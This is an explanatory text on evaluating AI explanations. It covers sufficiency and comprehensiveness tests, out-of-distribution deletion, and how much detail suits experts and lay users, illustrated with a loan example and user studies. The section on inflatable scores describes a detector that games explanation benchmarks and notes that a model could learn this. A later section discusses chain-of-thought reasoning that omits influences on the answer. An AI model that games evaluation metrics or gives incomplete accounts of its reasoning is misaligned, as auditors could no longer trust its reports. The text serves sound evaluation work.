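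Adding true facts to an explanation can also lower the probability of refusal. If the bank says she has no steady income and adds that she has never defaulted, the probability falls from 87.5% to 75%. Adding her low debt as well lowers it to 50%. Both facts are in her favour, so they make a refusal harder to predict. Adding the short account history raises it to 100%.

This makes a short explanation harder to find and increases the computation needed. For example, a search might start with all four facts and drop each one in turn if the probability stays at 85% or more. It tries to drop the income first, then the account history, and keeps both because the probability would fall to 50% each time. It then drops the other two facts, both favourable, without any loss and stops with two reasons, although the income alone would have passed. A second round would find that the income is enough,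 because the two favourable facts are gone by then.

The result also depends on which applicants the probability is calculated over. Suppose that 90% of them have never defaulted, while the other inputs are still evenly split. The probability of refusal is now 43.75% with nothing fixed and 77.5% for those without a steady income, so the single reason no longer passes the 85% threshold, even though the program and the applicant haven't changed. Bassan, Huang and Katz distinguish between distributions that treat inputs as independent and distributions taken from real records, which preserve links between inputs. If people with steady incomes usually have long account histories too, independent draws will produce many applicants of a kind the bank rarely sees.

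The auditor wants reasons that hold for the whole rule. A strict global sufficient reason must fix the output for every possible applicant. In the loan program, only the full set of four inputs does this, because each input decides at least one case. The probabilistic version is more useful to him because it averages the probability over all applicants. If all combinations are equally common, the default record and steady income together reach 90.6%. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that this average never falls when an input is added. The average can still hide exceptions, and a summary based on those two inputs would miss the applicant who gets a loan without a steady income.

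### Why a counterfactual answers a different question

A counterfactual changes the inputs that a sufficient reason would hold fixed. Formally, it corresponds to a contrastive reason, a set of inputs that could be changed to alter the output while all other inputs stay the same. The refused applicant has two contrastive reasons with only one input each, her income and her account history, because changing either one could reverse the refusal.

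Either change would certainly get her the loan, but the two facts score 87.5% and 75% as probabilistic reasons for the refusal. If she used those scores to decide what to do next, she would wrongly conclude that a longer account history was less likely to work.

The loan officer, by contrast, may suspect that the bank has recorded the applicant's debt wrongly and want to know whether to reopen the case. The sufficient reason is enough for him to decide, because it shows that the program would refuse her whatever her debt, as long as her income and account history are correct. A list of changes that would win approval does not show this directly. The bank therefore has to choose the kind of reason based on the user's task before it chooses a threshold.

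### Keeping and removing the cited inputs

A text of several hundred words has far too many combinations of words to test them all, so researchers test a few. They keep only the words that the explanation cites and check whether the output stays the same, then remove those words and check whether it changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these two steps into scores that later work still uses. Its benchmark consists of seven collections of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer.

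Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer when it reads the whole text x, and let r be the cited words. The two scores are:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a film review being favourable. The probability is 85% when the model is given only the cited words and 30% when it is given only the rest of the review. The sufficiency score is the drop from 90% to 85%, or 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is the drop from 90% to 30%, or 0.60. The explanation does well on both, because a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness scores. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

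The loan case shows why both tests are necessary. If the program also refused everyone from the applicant's postcode, her income and account history would still guarantee a refusal, so the bank could cite only those two facts and pass the sufficiency test without mentioning the postcode. Replacing the two facts with favourable ones would expose the omission, because the program would still refuse her.

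Many explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a passage, so the tester has to decide how many words to count as cited. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They compared three methods with random scores. One used the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word as it processes the text. Another used gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in each word would affect the output. The third, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the results. These are the scores for film reviews:

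| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with passages people marked (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The words highlighted by attention matched people's choices best, but the model depended more on the words highlighted by LIME. A developer who judged the methods by how sensible the highlighted words looked would have wrongly chosen attention.

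In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration assess the plausibility of explanations for medical images separately from their fidelity to the model. They measure plausibility as agreement with what an expert would mark. They tested two kinds of heatmap on synthetic breast X-rays in which they knew exactly where each lesion was. One kind overlapped the lesions much better than the other, which makes it more plausible but does not show that the network relied on those pixels. Poor overlap is also ambiguous, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, because either the heatmap is wrong or the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

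The random row is there because the raw scores depend on the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words scored 0.005 for sufficiency, where lower is better. That was slightly better than attention (0.022) and gradients (0.031). The model was poor at this task. If a model's confidence hardly changes no matter what it reads, almost any selection of words will look sufficient.

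Redundant inputs cause the opposite error. The applicant who scores 7 would still score 5 and get the loan if the bank removed his steady income. He would also score 5 if the bank instead removed his long account history and low debt. Each test suggests that the removed facts did not matter, but without all three he would score 3.

Recent studies have extended the method to other kinds of explanation and model. Sun compares scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, and keeps the number of words equal because longer explanations leave more of the text in place, which gives them an advantage in the sufficiency test. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It divides the picture into up to 20 groups of regions and blurs them one group at a time, starting with those the explanation rates highest. It then starts from a fully blurred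 picture and restores the groups in the same order. If the explanation is faithful, the model's response should collapse quickly in the first run and recover quickly in the second.

### What replaces a removed input

A computer program can't leave out an input, so the tester has to replace it with something. In the loan program, an obvious choice is 0, but the applicant's two reasons for refusal are already 0. "Removing" them changes nothing, so the tester would conclude that they had no effect. The sufficiency test doesn't work either. Whichever of her facts the bank keeps, if it sets the others to 0, she scores at most 4 and the program refuses her, so every explanation passes, including an empty one.

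Bassan, Eliav and Gur sort earlier methods by how they treat the inputs the explanation does not cite. A baseline sufficient reason preserves the output when those inputs take one fixed set of values. For language models, these values are often a mask symbol that stands for a missing word. A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves the output with high probability when those inputs come from a distribution. A robust sufficient reason preserves the output for every value of those inputs within some range, which suits safety-critical systems because one exception could be serious.

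Most of the tests that Dembinsky and colleagues collected in this area keep or remove inputs, and 75 of the 362 publications in their review propose a version of that approach. The review also lists two other measures under the name "sufficiency", both for explanations made of concepts, which are properties that people can recognise, such as a visual pattern. Yeh and colleagues train a second model to reconstruct the original model's internal activity from the explanation, then measure how well the reconstruction predicts the output. Dasgupta and colleagues find all the inputs that received the same explanation and count how many also received the same output.

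The same explanation can meet some of these definitions and fail others. The table applies five of them to the refused applicant. The last row assumes that the bank gives these explanations only to people it has refused.

| Meaning of "sufficient" | "No steady income" | "No steady income and a short account history" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal remains with all other inputs at 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal remains with all other inputs at 1 | No, she scores 5 | Yes |
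| Probability of refusal with the other inputs drawn evenly | 87.5% | 100% |
| Refusal remains for any values of the other inputs | No | Yes |
| Share of people with this explanation who got the same decision | 100% | 100% |

The last definition measures whether the bank uses its explanations consistently. It would also give 100% to "Your application arrived on a weekday" if only refused applicants received that sentence. Anyone who reports that an explanation is sufficient therefore needs to state which definition they used and what they replaced the other inputs with. If the explanation has to support a guarantee, only the definition that lets the other inputs take any values is adequate.

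### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

The most serious objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, which researchers call out of distribution. A film review that consists of the word "positive" and 300 blanks does not resemble any real review. If the model's output changes, it may be because the deletion removed important information or because the model responds erratically to such strange text.

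Searching for short explanations can make this worse, because shorter explanations leave more unusual mixed inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur explain that a program looking for the smallest sufficient set tries many mixed inputs, and some sets may preserve the output only because the model behaves oddly on the mixture.

One remedy is Remove and Retrain, a method that Dembinsky and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues. The tester deletes the supposedly important inputs from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much worse it performs. The new model was trained on incomplete inputs, so they no longer differ from its training data. But it may have learned to rely on different information than the original model did. The test also measures how informative the chosen inputs are on average, so it can't check the explanation that one refused applicant received.

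A milder approach trains the existing model a little further on texts with parts masked out. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this, then runs a statistical test of whether the masked texts still fall outside the range of texts the model was trained on. *F-Fidelity* (2024) masks a random share of each input, up to a set limit, during the extra training and keeps its later deletions within that limit. The extra training changes the model, so if the bank keeps using the original to make decisions, it is checking its explanations on a similar but different model.

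Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a softer form of deletion that keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of removing the top words and keeping the rest. Their method then measures how far the model's next-word predictions move. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an explanation method can look more sufficient under this test just by giving everything a high score, because more of the text is then kept. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency score of 0.132, where higher is better. Three established gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and scored below 0.09.

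Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% on two language models and five sets of texts. Random scores then came last for sufficiency on both models, as they should. On one model, the highest average was 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. On the other, it was 0.467, compared with 0.365. No method was clearly best.

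The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring. Three of the eight real methods scored below random on one model, and two did on the other. Huang and Chan's new method had the highest average on both models, but they also designed the measure, and they acknowledge that their method suits soft deletions better than hard ones.

Huang and Chan found that methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. This is their most important result for anyone writing short explanations, because users who see highlighted text usually read only the top few words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank those words badly or the models need more context to do the task. Either way, the test gives little evidence that a few top-ranked words are better than a few random ones.

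Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid much of the problem by training a network to produce its own sufficient reasons. For each input, the network gives an answer and marks parts of the input. It then processes the input again with the unmarked parts replaced. Training rewards the network for getting the answer right, for reaching the same answer both times and for marking few parts. Without the reward for brevity, it could mark everything, since the full input is always sufficient. They report that the networks predicted about as well as ordinary ones and produced concise, faithful sets much faster than methods that search for them after training. The method is attractive for a developer who is about to train a model, but it can't explain a model already in use.

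### Scores that a developer can inflate

Because the test inputs don't look like normal text, the scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether the input is a normal text, only the cited words or a text without them, and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a collection of medical trial reports, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention scores and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random words. Neither the model's accuracy on normal texts nor the quality of the explanations changed.

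A bank that publishes its own scores could do this deliberately, and a model might learn to do it if training rewards the score. An outside auditor should therefore choose the replacement values and not announce them in advance.

Comparing scores between models also requires care. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) cites findings that even untrained models can score well above random masking, and that the same explanation method gets quite different scores on different models. If one bank's model scores higher than another's, the difference may reflect how the two models respond to masked text. Deletion tests are safer for comparing several explanations of one model, including a random explanation of the same length. Dembinsky and colleagues also advise using several measures with different reasonable settings. If an explanation beats the random one only when the missing words are replaced with blanks,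 and not with other words, the developer should not rely on it.

### Written reasoning that leaves something out

Sufficiency is harder to judge for the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer, because a reader cannot tell from its sentences whether it omits something that influenced the answer.

Omissions can arise without any attempt to deceive. A model's final answer draws on the original request as well as the reasoning it has just written, so a fact in the request can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a language model, which wrote that it refused the applicant because she lacked a steady income and had a short account history. This explanation would be just as plausible if her postcode had also influenced the decision.

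Readability and completeness therefore need separate tests. A tester can judge readability by checking whether people can follow each step of the text. To measure completeness, she has to change the input. She could take 200 applications, change only the postcode in each and run the model again. Suppose 40 decisions change, and the postcode appears in the written reasoning for ten of them. The postcode's influence is then disclosed in 25% of the cases where it seems to have mattered, even if all 200 texts are readable.

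The tester also needs to run the unchanged applications twice, because a language model's output is often partly random. If eight of the 200 decisions change between identical runs, chance could account for about eight of the 40. The test also covers only the influences she thought to vary. If applicants' first names also affect the decisions, changing postcodes will not reveal it.

Attribution methods can help her decide what to try. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps the model's written reasoning fixed while blurring the picture or replacing words in the question. If blurring one corner of the picture makes the written response much less likely, but the response never mentions that corner, she has a specific omission to investigate.

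She can also adapt the two deletion tests to the text itself. To test sufficiency, she removes the final answer and asks a second reader to work it out from the reasoning. A capable reader might solve the problem without help, so a comparable reader should get only the original question. The difference between their success rates shows how much the reasoning helped. It does not show that the model followed those steps, because a sound argument written to justify an answer would help the reader just as much.

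To test comprehensiveness, she removes a step and lets the model continue. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the step or worked it out again, much as the applicant with 7 points could lose one advantage and still get his loan. The experiment by Du and colleagues showed that reading the text more closely does not reveal which happened.

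## Choosing how much detail to give experts and lay users

A developer who knows which facts an output depended on must still decide how much to tell each user about them. Many companies keep explanations short. In 2013, for example, the music service Pandora explained each recommendation in a single sentence. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that such short explanations kept people from understanding a recommender well enough to correct its mistakes. They tested this on their own recommender, which relied on similar listeners and decision trees.

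### Four ways to explain a music recommender

The researchers recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper that combined soundness and completeness in one of four ways. To measure each participant's mental model (their own picture of how the system works), a researcher asked after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

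| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental-model scores, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores, and a high perceived effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Completeness seemed to help, although the researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overload people and the medium one to work best. The eight people with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 correct mentions of features that the recommender used and 4.6 mentions of features that it did not use. The other nine averaged 4.3 and 6.3. The eight also thought the explanations were more worth the effort.

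Explanations that were sound but incomplete were less useful. People who read about the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for everyone else. Most of those who also had an overview of the whole system ended with good mental models, unlike those without it.

One participant who saw the single-feature explanations couldn't understand why they kept citing only loudness, and not energy or anything else. This group rightly doubted the explanations' accuracy, but also rated them as incomplete, although the explanations covered every stage of the process. An oversimplified reason can therefore make users distrust the true information around it. Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless suggest that if users find full explanations too much effort, designers should reduce soundness before completeness. Less sound explanations may be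 tolerable for song recommendations, but not for loan refusals.

With only four or five people per version, one talkative participant could shift an average, so the study can't establish the size of any effect. The scoring also favoured complete explanations to some extent, because the overview described the same process that participants had to describe. Still, the study shows that full explanations need not overwhelm lay users who have plenty of time and a researcher beside them. It also revealed a misunderstanding that a questionnaire might have missed. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

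### When more detail does harm

Much larger experiments have found that detail can make people worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

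People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following them more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the formula moved further towards this inflated price than people who could not. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and typical US prices.

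Later experiments suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When participants estimated each price before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Adding one sentence relevant to the decision, a note that pointed out unusual apartments, almost eliminated the harm from showing the formula. The evidence comes from only two odd apartments, one of them invented, but it suggests that if a bank shows its loan officers every weight, they may check the arithmetic and overlook a strange application.

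Length causes a different problem when a language model justifies its own answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. In the part that varied length, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

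The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, while the models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the hundred-word explanations did not convey.

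When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal probability, people distinguished right from wrong answers better. The models are now old. Most participants also lacked the specialist knowledge to check an answer themselves, so experts might react differently.

These results are consistent with the music study, because the extra information served a different purpose. Participants in the music study had to describe how the recommender worked, and the added pages contained that information. People who judged a language model's answers needed reasons to doubt them, but the added words mostly supported the answers. Neither adding nor cutting detail is a safe rule, so a developer should check whether each additional sentence helps with the task she wrote down.

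### Why the right amount depends on expertise

Experts and novices may need different amounts of detail because working memory is limited. According to cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, working memory has to handle the difficulty of the material, needless distractions, and the work of connecting new information to old. Novices have few connections to draw on, so guidance saves them effort. Experts already have those connections, so guidance gives them the extra work of reading it and reconciling it with what they know. Help that benefits novices can therefore hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

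In *I don't know anything about laptops!*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in a chatbot that advises laptop buyers. They divided 251 people into novices and experts based on how they rated their own knowledge, then gave each person one of four kinds of advice. Afterwards, participants rated how appropriate the amount of information was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Advice about the laptop's memory | Novices' rating | Experts' rating |
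|---|---|---|
| The recommended size, such as 8–16 GB | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Size and a category, such as "mid-range" | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Size and a sentence on what memory does | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| Size, category and sentence | 3.91 | 3.96 |

Novices rated the fullest version significantly higher than the versions that gave only the size or the size with a category. They also felt they had learned more from the versions with a sentence of explanation. Experts' ratings did not differ statistically significantly between versions, but their average was also highest for the fullest one. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend one version for everybody.

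That is reasonable when the extra help is one sentence, which an expert can quickly skip, but experts may not tolerate ten pages of background. With about 30 experts for each version, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also measured people's opinions, not whether they chose a better laptop.

In their comments, nearly half of the novices were confused by technical terms or wanted to know what the parts of a laptop did. The experts more often wanted facts that the chatbot had left out, such as prices and brands. Expertise changes which facts a user needs as well as how many. For example, a loan officer needs to know which entry in the file to check, but not what "default" means.

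Expertise also varies by subject. A doctor may know a disease well but know nothing about neural networks, so an explanation for her can use medical terms freely but should explain statistical ones. A label such as "expert" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies the subject.

### Letting the system choose

A system can serve different users by choosing a version for each before they ask. The simplest method is to assign each user a level based on their job. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with an AI assistant that answers questions about a business software platform. Novices received longer answers with examples and step-by-step directions, while experts received short, technical ones.

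Sixteen users of the platform took two ten-minute exams of eight questions each, one with the ordinary assistant and one with the adapted assistant. Three experts finished without help, which left 13 people to analyse. Where they consulted the assistant, their average score was 58.1% with the ordinary version and 62.0% with the adapted one. Novices and experts did better with the adapted version, but the average for intermediate users fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. With only four or five people in each group, any of these changes could be due to chance. Participants also rated the adapted assistant as more mentally demanding and slightly harder to understand.

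The researchers then showed four of the novices pairs of answers to their own questions, this time without a time limit. The novices judged the adapted answer more helpful in 79% of comparisons and easier to understand in 86%. The long answers were the same as before, but the novices now had time to read them. An amount of detail that suits a lay user with time to read may therefore be wrong for the same person on a deadline, and a system that adapts only to expertise will not adjust for the difference.

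A system can also guess expertise from the way someone writes, but the guess can be wrong when people copy text they didn't write. In earlier records from the platform, experts had written longer questions with more jargon than less experienced users. During the exam, novices often copied the wording of the exam questions, so their messages were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon. A system that relied on length and jargon would have given short, technical answers to the people who most needed help. A bank's chatbot could make the same mistake with an applicant who pastes "insufficient account tenure" from her refusal letter.

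*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) is designed to avoid such errors by combining the text with typing rhythm. It records how long a user holds each key, how long they pause between keys and how often they delete something. One computer science expert asked a chatbot to tell him everything about two methods of scheduling tasks. From the text alone, the system classified him as a novice who wanted an overview. When the system also used his typing rhythm, it classified him correctly, because he typed the technical terms fluently.

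Forty people in chemistry, computer science and business asked 1,270 questions and rated their own expertise for each on a five-level scale. Using the text and typing data, the system estimated these ratings with an average error of 0.40 of a level. With the text alone, the error was 0.49, so the typing data made only a modest difference. To reach this accuracy, the system also needed ten earlier questions from the same user, with that user's ratings, and it did worse when the examples came from other people.

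Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot matched its answers to the level people reported. In a follow-up, 16 of the participants compared three answers to each question. They rated answers without adaptation 3.59, answers based on their self-rated level 4.01, and answers based on the system's guesses 3.98. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Guessing can therefore save users from having to state their level, but it did not produce better answers than asking them. Higher satisfaction also doesn't prove that users understood the answers. Park and colleagues warn that typing records could identify a person, and that a motor impairment or an unfamiliar keyboard could affect the system's estimate.

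*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people and also adapts to the user's state of mind. It chooses the level of detail, tone and format using an estimate of the user's attention and understanding, along with a record of which explanations similar users have accepted. For example, an expert who seems tired at the end of a shift would receive a few bullet points instead of a long list of steps.

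However, the test with 32 readers did not cover this guesswork. Each reader rated an initial explanation, chose a preferred level of detail, tone and format, and then rated a second version written to match. For a construction project, the 15 AI experts raised 21 of their ratings, lowered 10 and left 14 unchanged. The four experts in finance and management raised three and lowered seven. Of the 19 people who read an explanation meant to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary.

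In a separate test, five computer scientists read 72 explanations and tried to identify the intended audience of each. They were right in 49.8% of responses for the construction project and 62.4% for a farming project, compared with 33.3% for random choices among the three audiences. They recognised the versions for non-experts least often, at 36.7% and 23.3% respectively. This may be partly because Vázquez and colleagues had generated every combination of audience, detail, tone and format, so some explanations for non-experts were long and formal. Even so, a developer can't assume that a text suits lay users just because she told a language model to write for them. All five judges were computer scientists, so the test can't show whether lay users would have understood these versions.

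### Letting the user set the level

If users can judge their own level about as well as a system can, a developer can let them choose it. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, added a slider with five levels of complexity to a chatbot that explains scientific topics. Sixteen people, mostly from research and technical fields, explored subjects they knew little about, spending 15 minutes with the slider and 15 with an ordinary chatbot.

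Thirteen participants valued the control. When using the ordinary chatbot, seven typed out how complex they wanted the answer to be, including four who had not yet seen the slider. But ten wanted the levels to differ more, and some could hardly tell level one from level two, or level four from level five.

The researchers then checked whether the levels differed, using 98 scientific questions and five model configurations from 2025. They measured jargon, the number of separate facts, and length, each of which should rise at all four steps from the simplest version to the most complex. The best model increased jargon at every step on only 46% of questions, and the number of facts on 33%. Length was much easier, and one model increased it at every step on 99% of questions. A slider labelled "complexity" may therefore mostly control length. Newer models may do better, but the test is simple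 enough for developers to run on their own systems before offering the control.

A slider also relies on users to notice when they have too little information. Participants could tell when a text had too much jargon, but users can't see facts that the system has removed. If the bank's simplest level left out the account history, the applicant would have no reason to move the slider up. Every level has to include the facts her task requires, and the slider should change only the rest of the explanation.

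### Opening detail on demand

A layered explanation starts with a short version and lets users open more detail if they want it. An expert can go straight to the numbers, and a novice can open a definition without having to identify herself as a novice. The system doesn't have to estimate anyone's level of expertise, and users spend time only on the layers they open.

Kulesza and colleagues watched which pages people used. Participants consulted the page about the particular song for almost every recommendation, but rarely looked at the overview of how the system worked. Yet the overview was the most useful page for understanding the process, and half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly. The researchers therefore suggested layering the explanations, so that users might start with the one for a particular song and open the overview from there.

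The same observation shows that layering can fail, because people may never open the layer that would help them most. The first layer must therefore contain everything the user needs in order to pass her task. It should also list what the other layers contain, because readers tend to assume that a helpful speaker would have mentioned anything important.

None of these studies compared layering with an inferred level or a slider, so the case for layering rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The designs are easy to combine. A bank already knows whether it is writing to an applicant or to its own engineer, so it can choose the first layer to suit the reader's task and let the reader open or change the rest. If the bank also guesses the reader's expertise, it should use the guess only to suggest a level, so that the reader can correct a wrong guess with one click.

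### Easier wording and less content

The slider study measured jargon and facts separately because a writer can simplify a text by changing its words or by removing information. These examples do one or the other to the same loan explanation:

| Change | Text |
|---|---|
| None | The application scored 4 against a threshold of 5. Meeting either the income-stability criterion or the account-tenure criterion would have produced an approval. |
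| Easier wording | You scored 4 points and needed 5. You would have got the loan with either a steady income or an account you had held for a long time. |
| Less content | Meeting the income-stability criterion would have produced an approval. |

The version with easier wording contains the same facts as the original and is five words longer. The version with less content is much shorter but keeps the jargon, and the applicant no longer learns that a longer account history would have been enough. A developer who asks a language model to "make this simpler" may get either change or both, so she should compare the facts in the result with those in the original before using it.

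Easier wording can also take more computing. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes separate explanations of medical predictions for a machine-learning engineer, an expert in the subject and a non-technical user. For predictions of heart disease, an explanation for the engineer took an average of 1,131 to 1,347 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), depending on the method, and one for the non-technical user took 2,029 to 2,314. These counts include the model's input as well as its output, so they reflect the amount of computing better than the amount of reading. The paper also reports good satisfaction scores, but they came from a language model simulating users, so they are not evidence about people.

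Readers' ratings are not a reliable way to tell whether a simplified explanation is still accurate. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations that a language model had written from different amounts of information. The version with the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, was for lay users and was meant to make the system more transparent. But the model had received no information about the viewer's history or how the recommender had chosen the film, so it made up the viewer's preferences. The version with the lowest average, 3.12, was usually a single sentence based on the real link between a film the viewer had watched and the recommended one.

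People also tended to rate texts higher when they were longer or harder to read. They were rating recommendations made for someone else, so false claims about the viewer were hard to notice. A real viewer might object to an invented favourite film, but an applicant refused by a bank couldn't check an invented reason in the same way, because she can't see the program. The bank has to check each simplified explanation against the model.

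A simplified explanation must first keep whatever the pass condition requires. For the applicant, that includes both routes to approval and the word "either". The simplified version should also keep any warning that the case is unusual, since a short note of that kind helped people correct the apartment prices. If the model's output is uncertain, the explanation must keep that uncertainty too, because turning "probably" into a plain statement will make users more confident for no good reason.

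It also helps to tell users when the list of factors is complete. Participants in the music study imagined that the recommender listened to the singer's voice, and an applicant may imagine that the bank considered her postcode or her name. If the program used only four facts, a few words are enough to tell her so. An explanation can usually omit formulas, weights and technical names unless the user's task depends on them.

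### The loan refusal for three readers

The bank could send the applicant this explanation:

> We have refused your loan application. Our program used only four facts about you. Our records show that you have never defaulted on a loan and that your debt is low, which both helped you, but that you do not have a steady income or a long account history. Either one would have been enough for approval, with the other facts unchanged. We will look at your application again if you tell us that any of these facts are wrong.

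The applicant can use this explanation to plan a new application or dispute a mistake, and it contains no weights or scores. A real letter would also have to define a steady income and state how many years make an account history long, because she can't act on either term without knowing the bank's criteria.

The loan officer knows the terms but has to decide whether to overrule the program. His version is shorter and directs him to the entries that matter:

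> The application was refused because it scored 4 points and approval needs 5. It earned 3 of 3 points for no past default and 1 of 1 for low debt, but 0 of 2 for steady income and 0 of 1 for long account history. The income and account history entries are worth checking against the file, because if either is wrong and the rest are right, the applicant qualifies. If both are right, correcting the other entries cannot change the refusal.

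The engineer needs the rule as the program actually runs it:

> The program calculates score = 3 × no past default + 2 × steady income + 1 × long account history + 1 × low debt, and approves if the score is 5 or more. The inputs, in that order, are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which give a score of 4, so the decision is to refuse. The weights and threshold were read from the running program.

A table of what happens when each input changes by itself gives her something to test:

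| Input changed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No past default, from 1 to 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Steady income, from 0 to 1 | 6 | Approve |
| Long account history, from 0 to 1 | 5 | Approve |
| Low debt, from 1 to 0 | 3 | Refuse |

Suppose someone has set the threshold to 6 by mistake. The program still refuses the applicant, whose score is 4, but the row for account history now ends in a refusal, which the engineer can see is wrong. If the bank had written the applicant's letter by hand from the intended rule, the letter would be wrong too, because a long account history would no longer get her the loan. The bank can prevent such disagreements by generating all three versions from one record of what the program did.

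## Testing what users understood and how long it took them

The bank has written a letter for the applicant, a note for the loan officer and a rule for the engineer. It still has to find out whether these readers understand them. It can ask people how satisfied they are, ask them to predict the program's outputs, ask them what would happen if an applicant's details changed, or observe the decisions they make. Each of these measures is harder to carry out than the one before it but gives stronger evidence.

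In medicine, researchers often settle for easier measures. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with users. Thirty-three evaluated understanding, but 17 of those relied only on users' own reports of it, and just two used questionnaires to draw out users' mental models. Thirty-one studies evaluated trust, 23 evaluated task performance and 12 evaluated speed. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

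### Asking users whether they are satisfied

Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. Users say how far they agree that they understood the explanation, that it was satisfying, detailed enough, complete, usable, useful and accurate, and that it helped them judge when to trust the system.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave the scale to ten novices and ten experts who had tried three kinds of explanation in a machine-learning program. The median answer was 4 or 5 out of 5 on every quality. Experts were more critical of the level of detail and the completeness, although with so few people the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A developer can use such complaints to decide where to look for a missing fact. The scale takes only a few minutes, so she can add it to any other test.

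However, an inaccurate explanation can still get high ratings, as happened with the film recommendations. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, asked 20 students and researchers about a system that answers questions on diabetes predictions. More than 90% said it helped them trust the AI and satisfied their curiosity. The system scored 25% on an automatic measure of how faithful its written explanations were to the material they were based on. Automatic scores can be wrong too, but the participants had little chance of noticing a mismatch.

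### Empty explanations against useful ones

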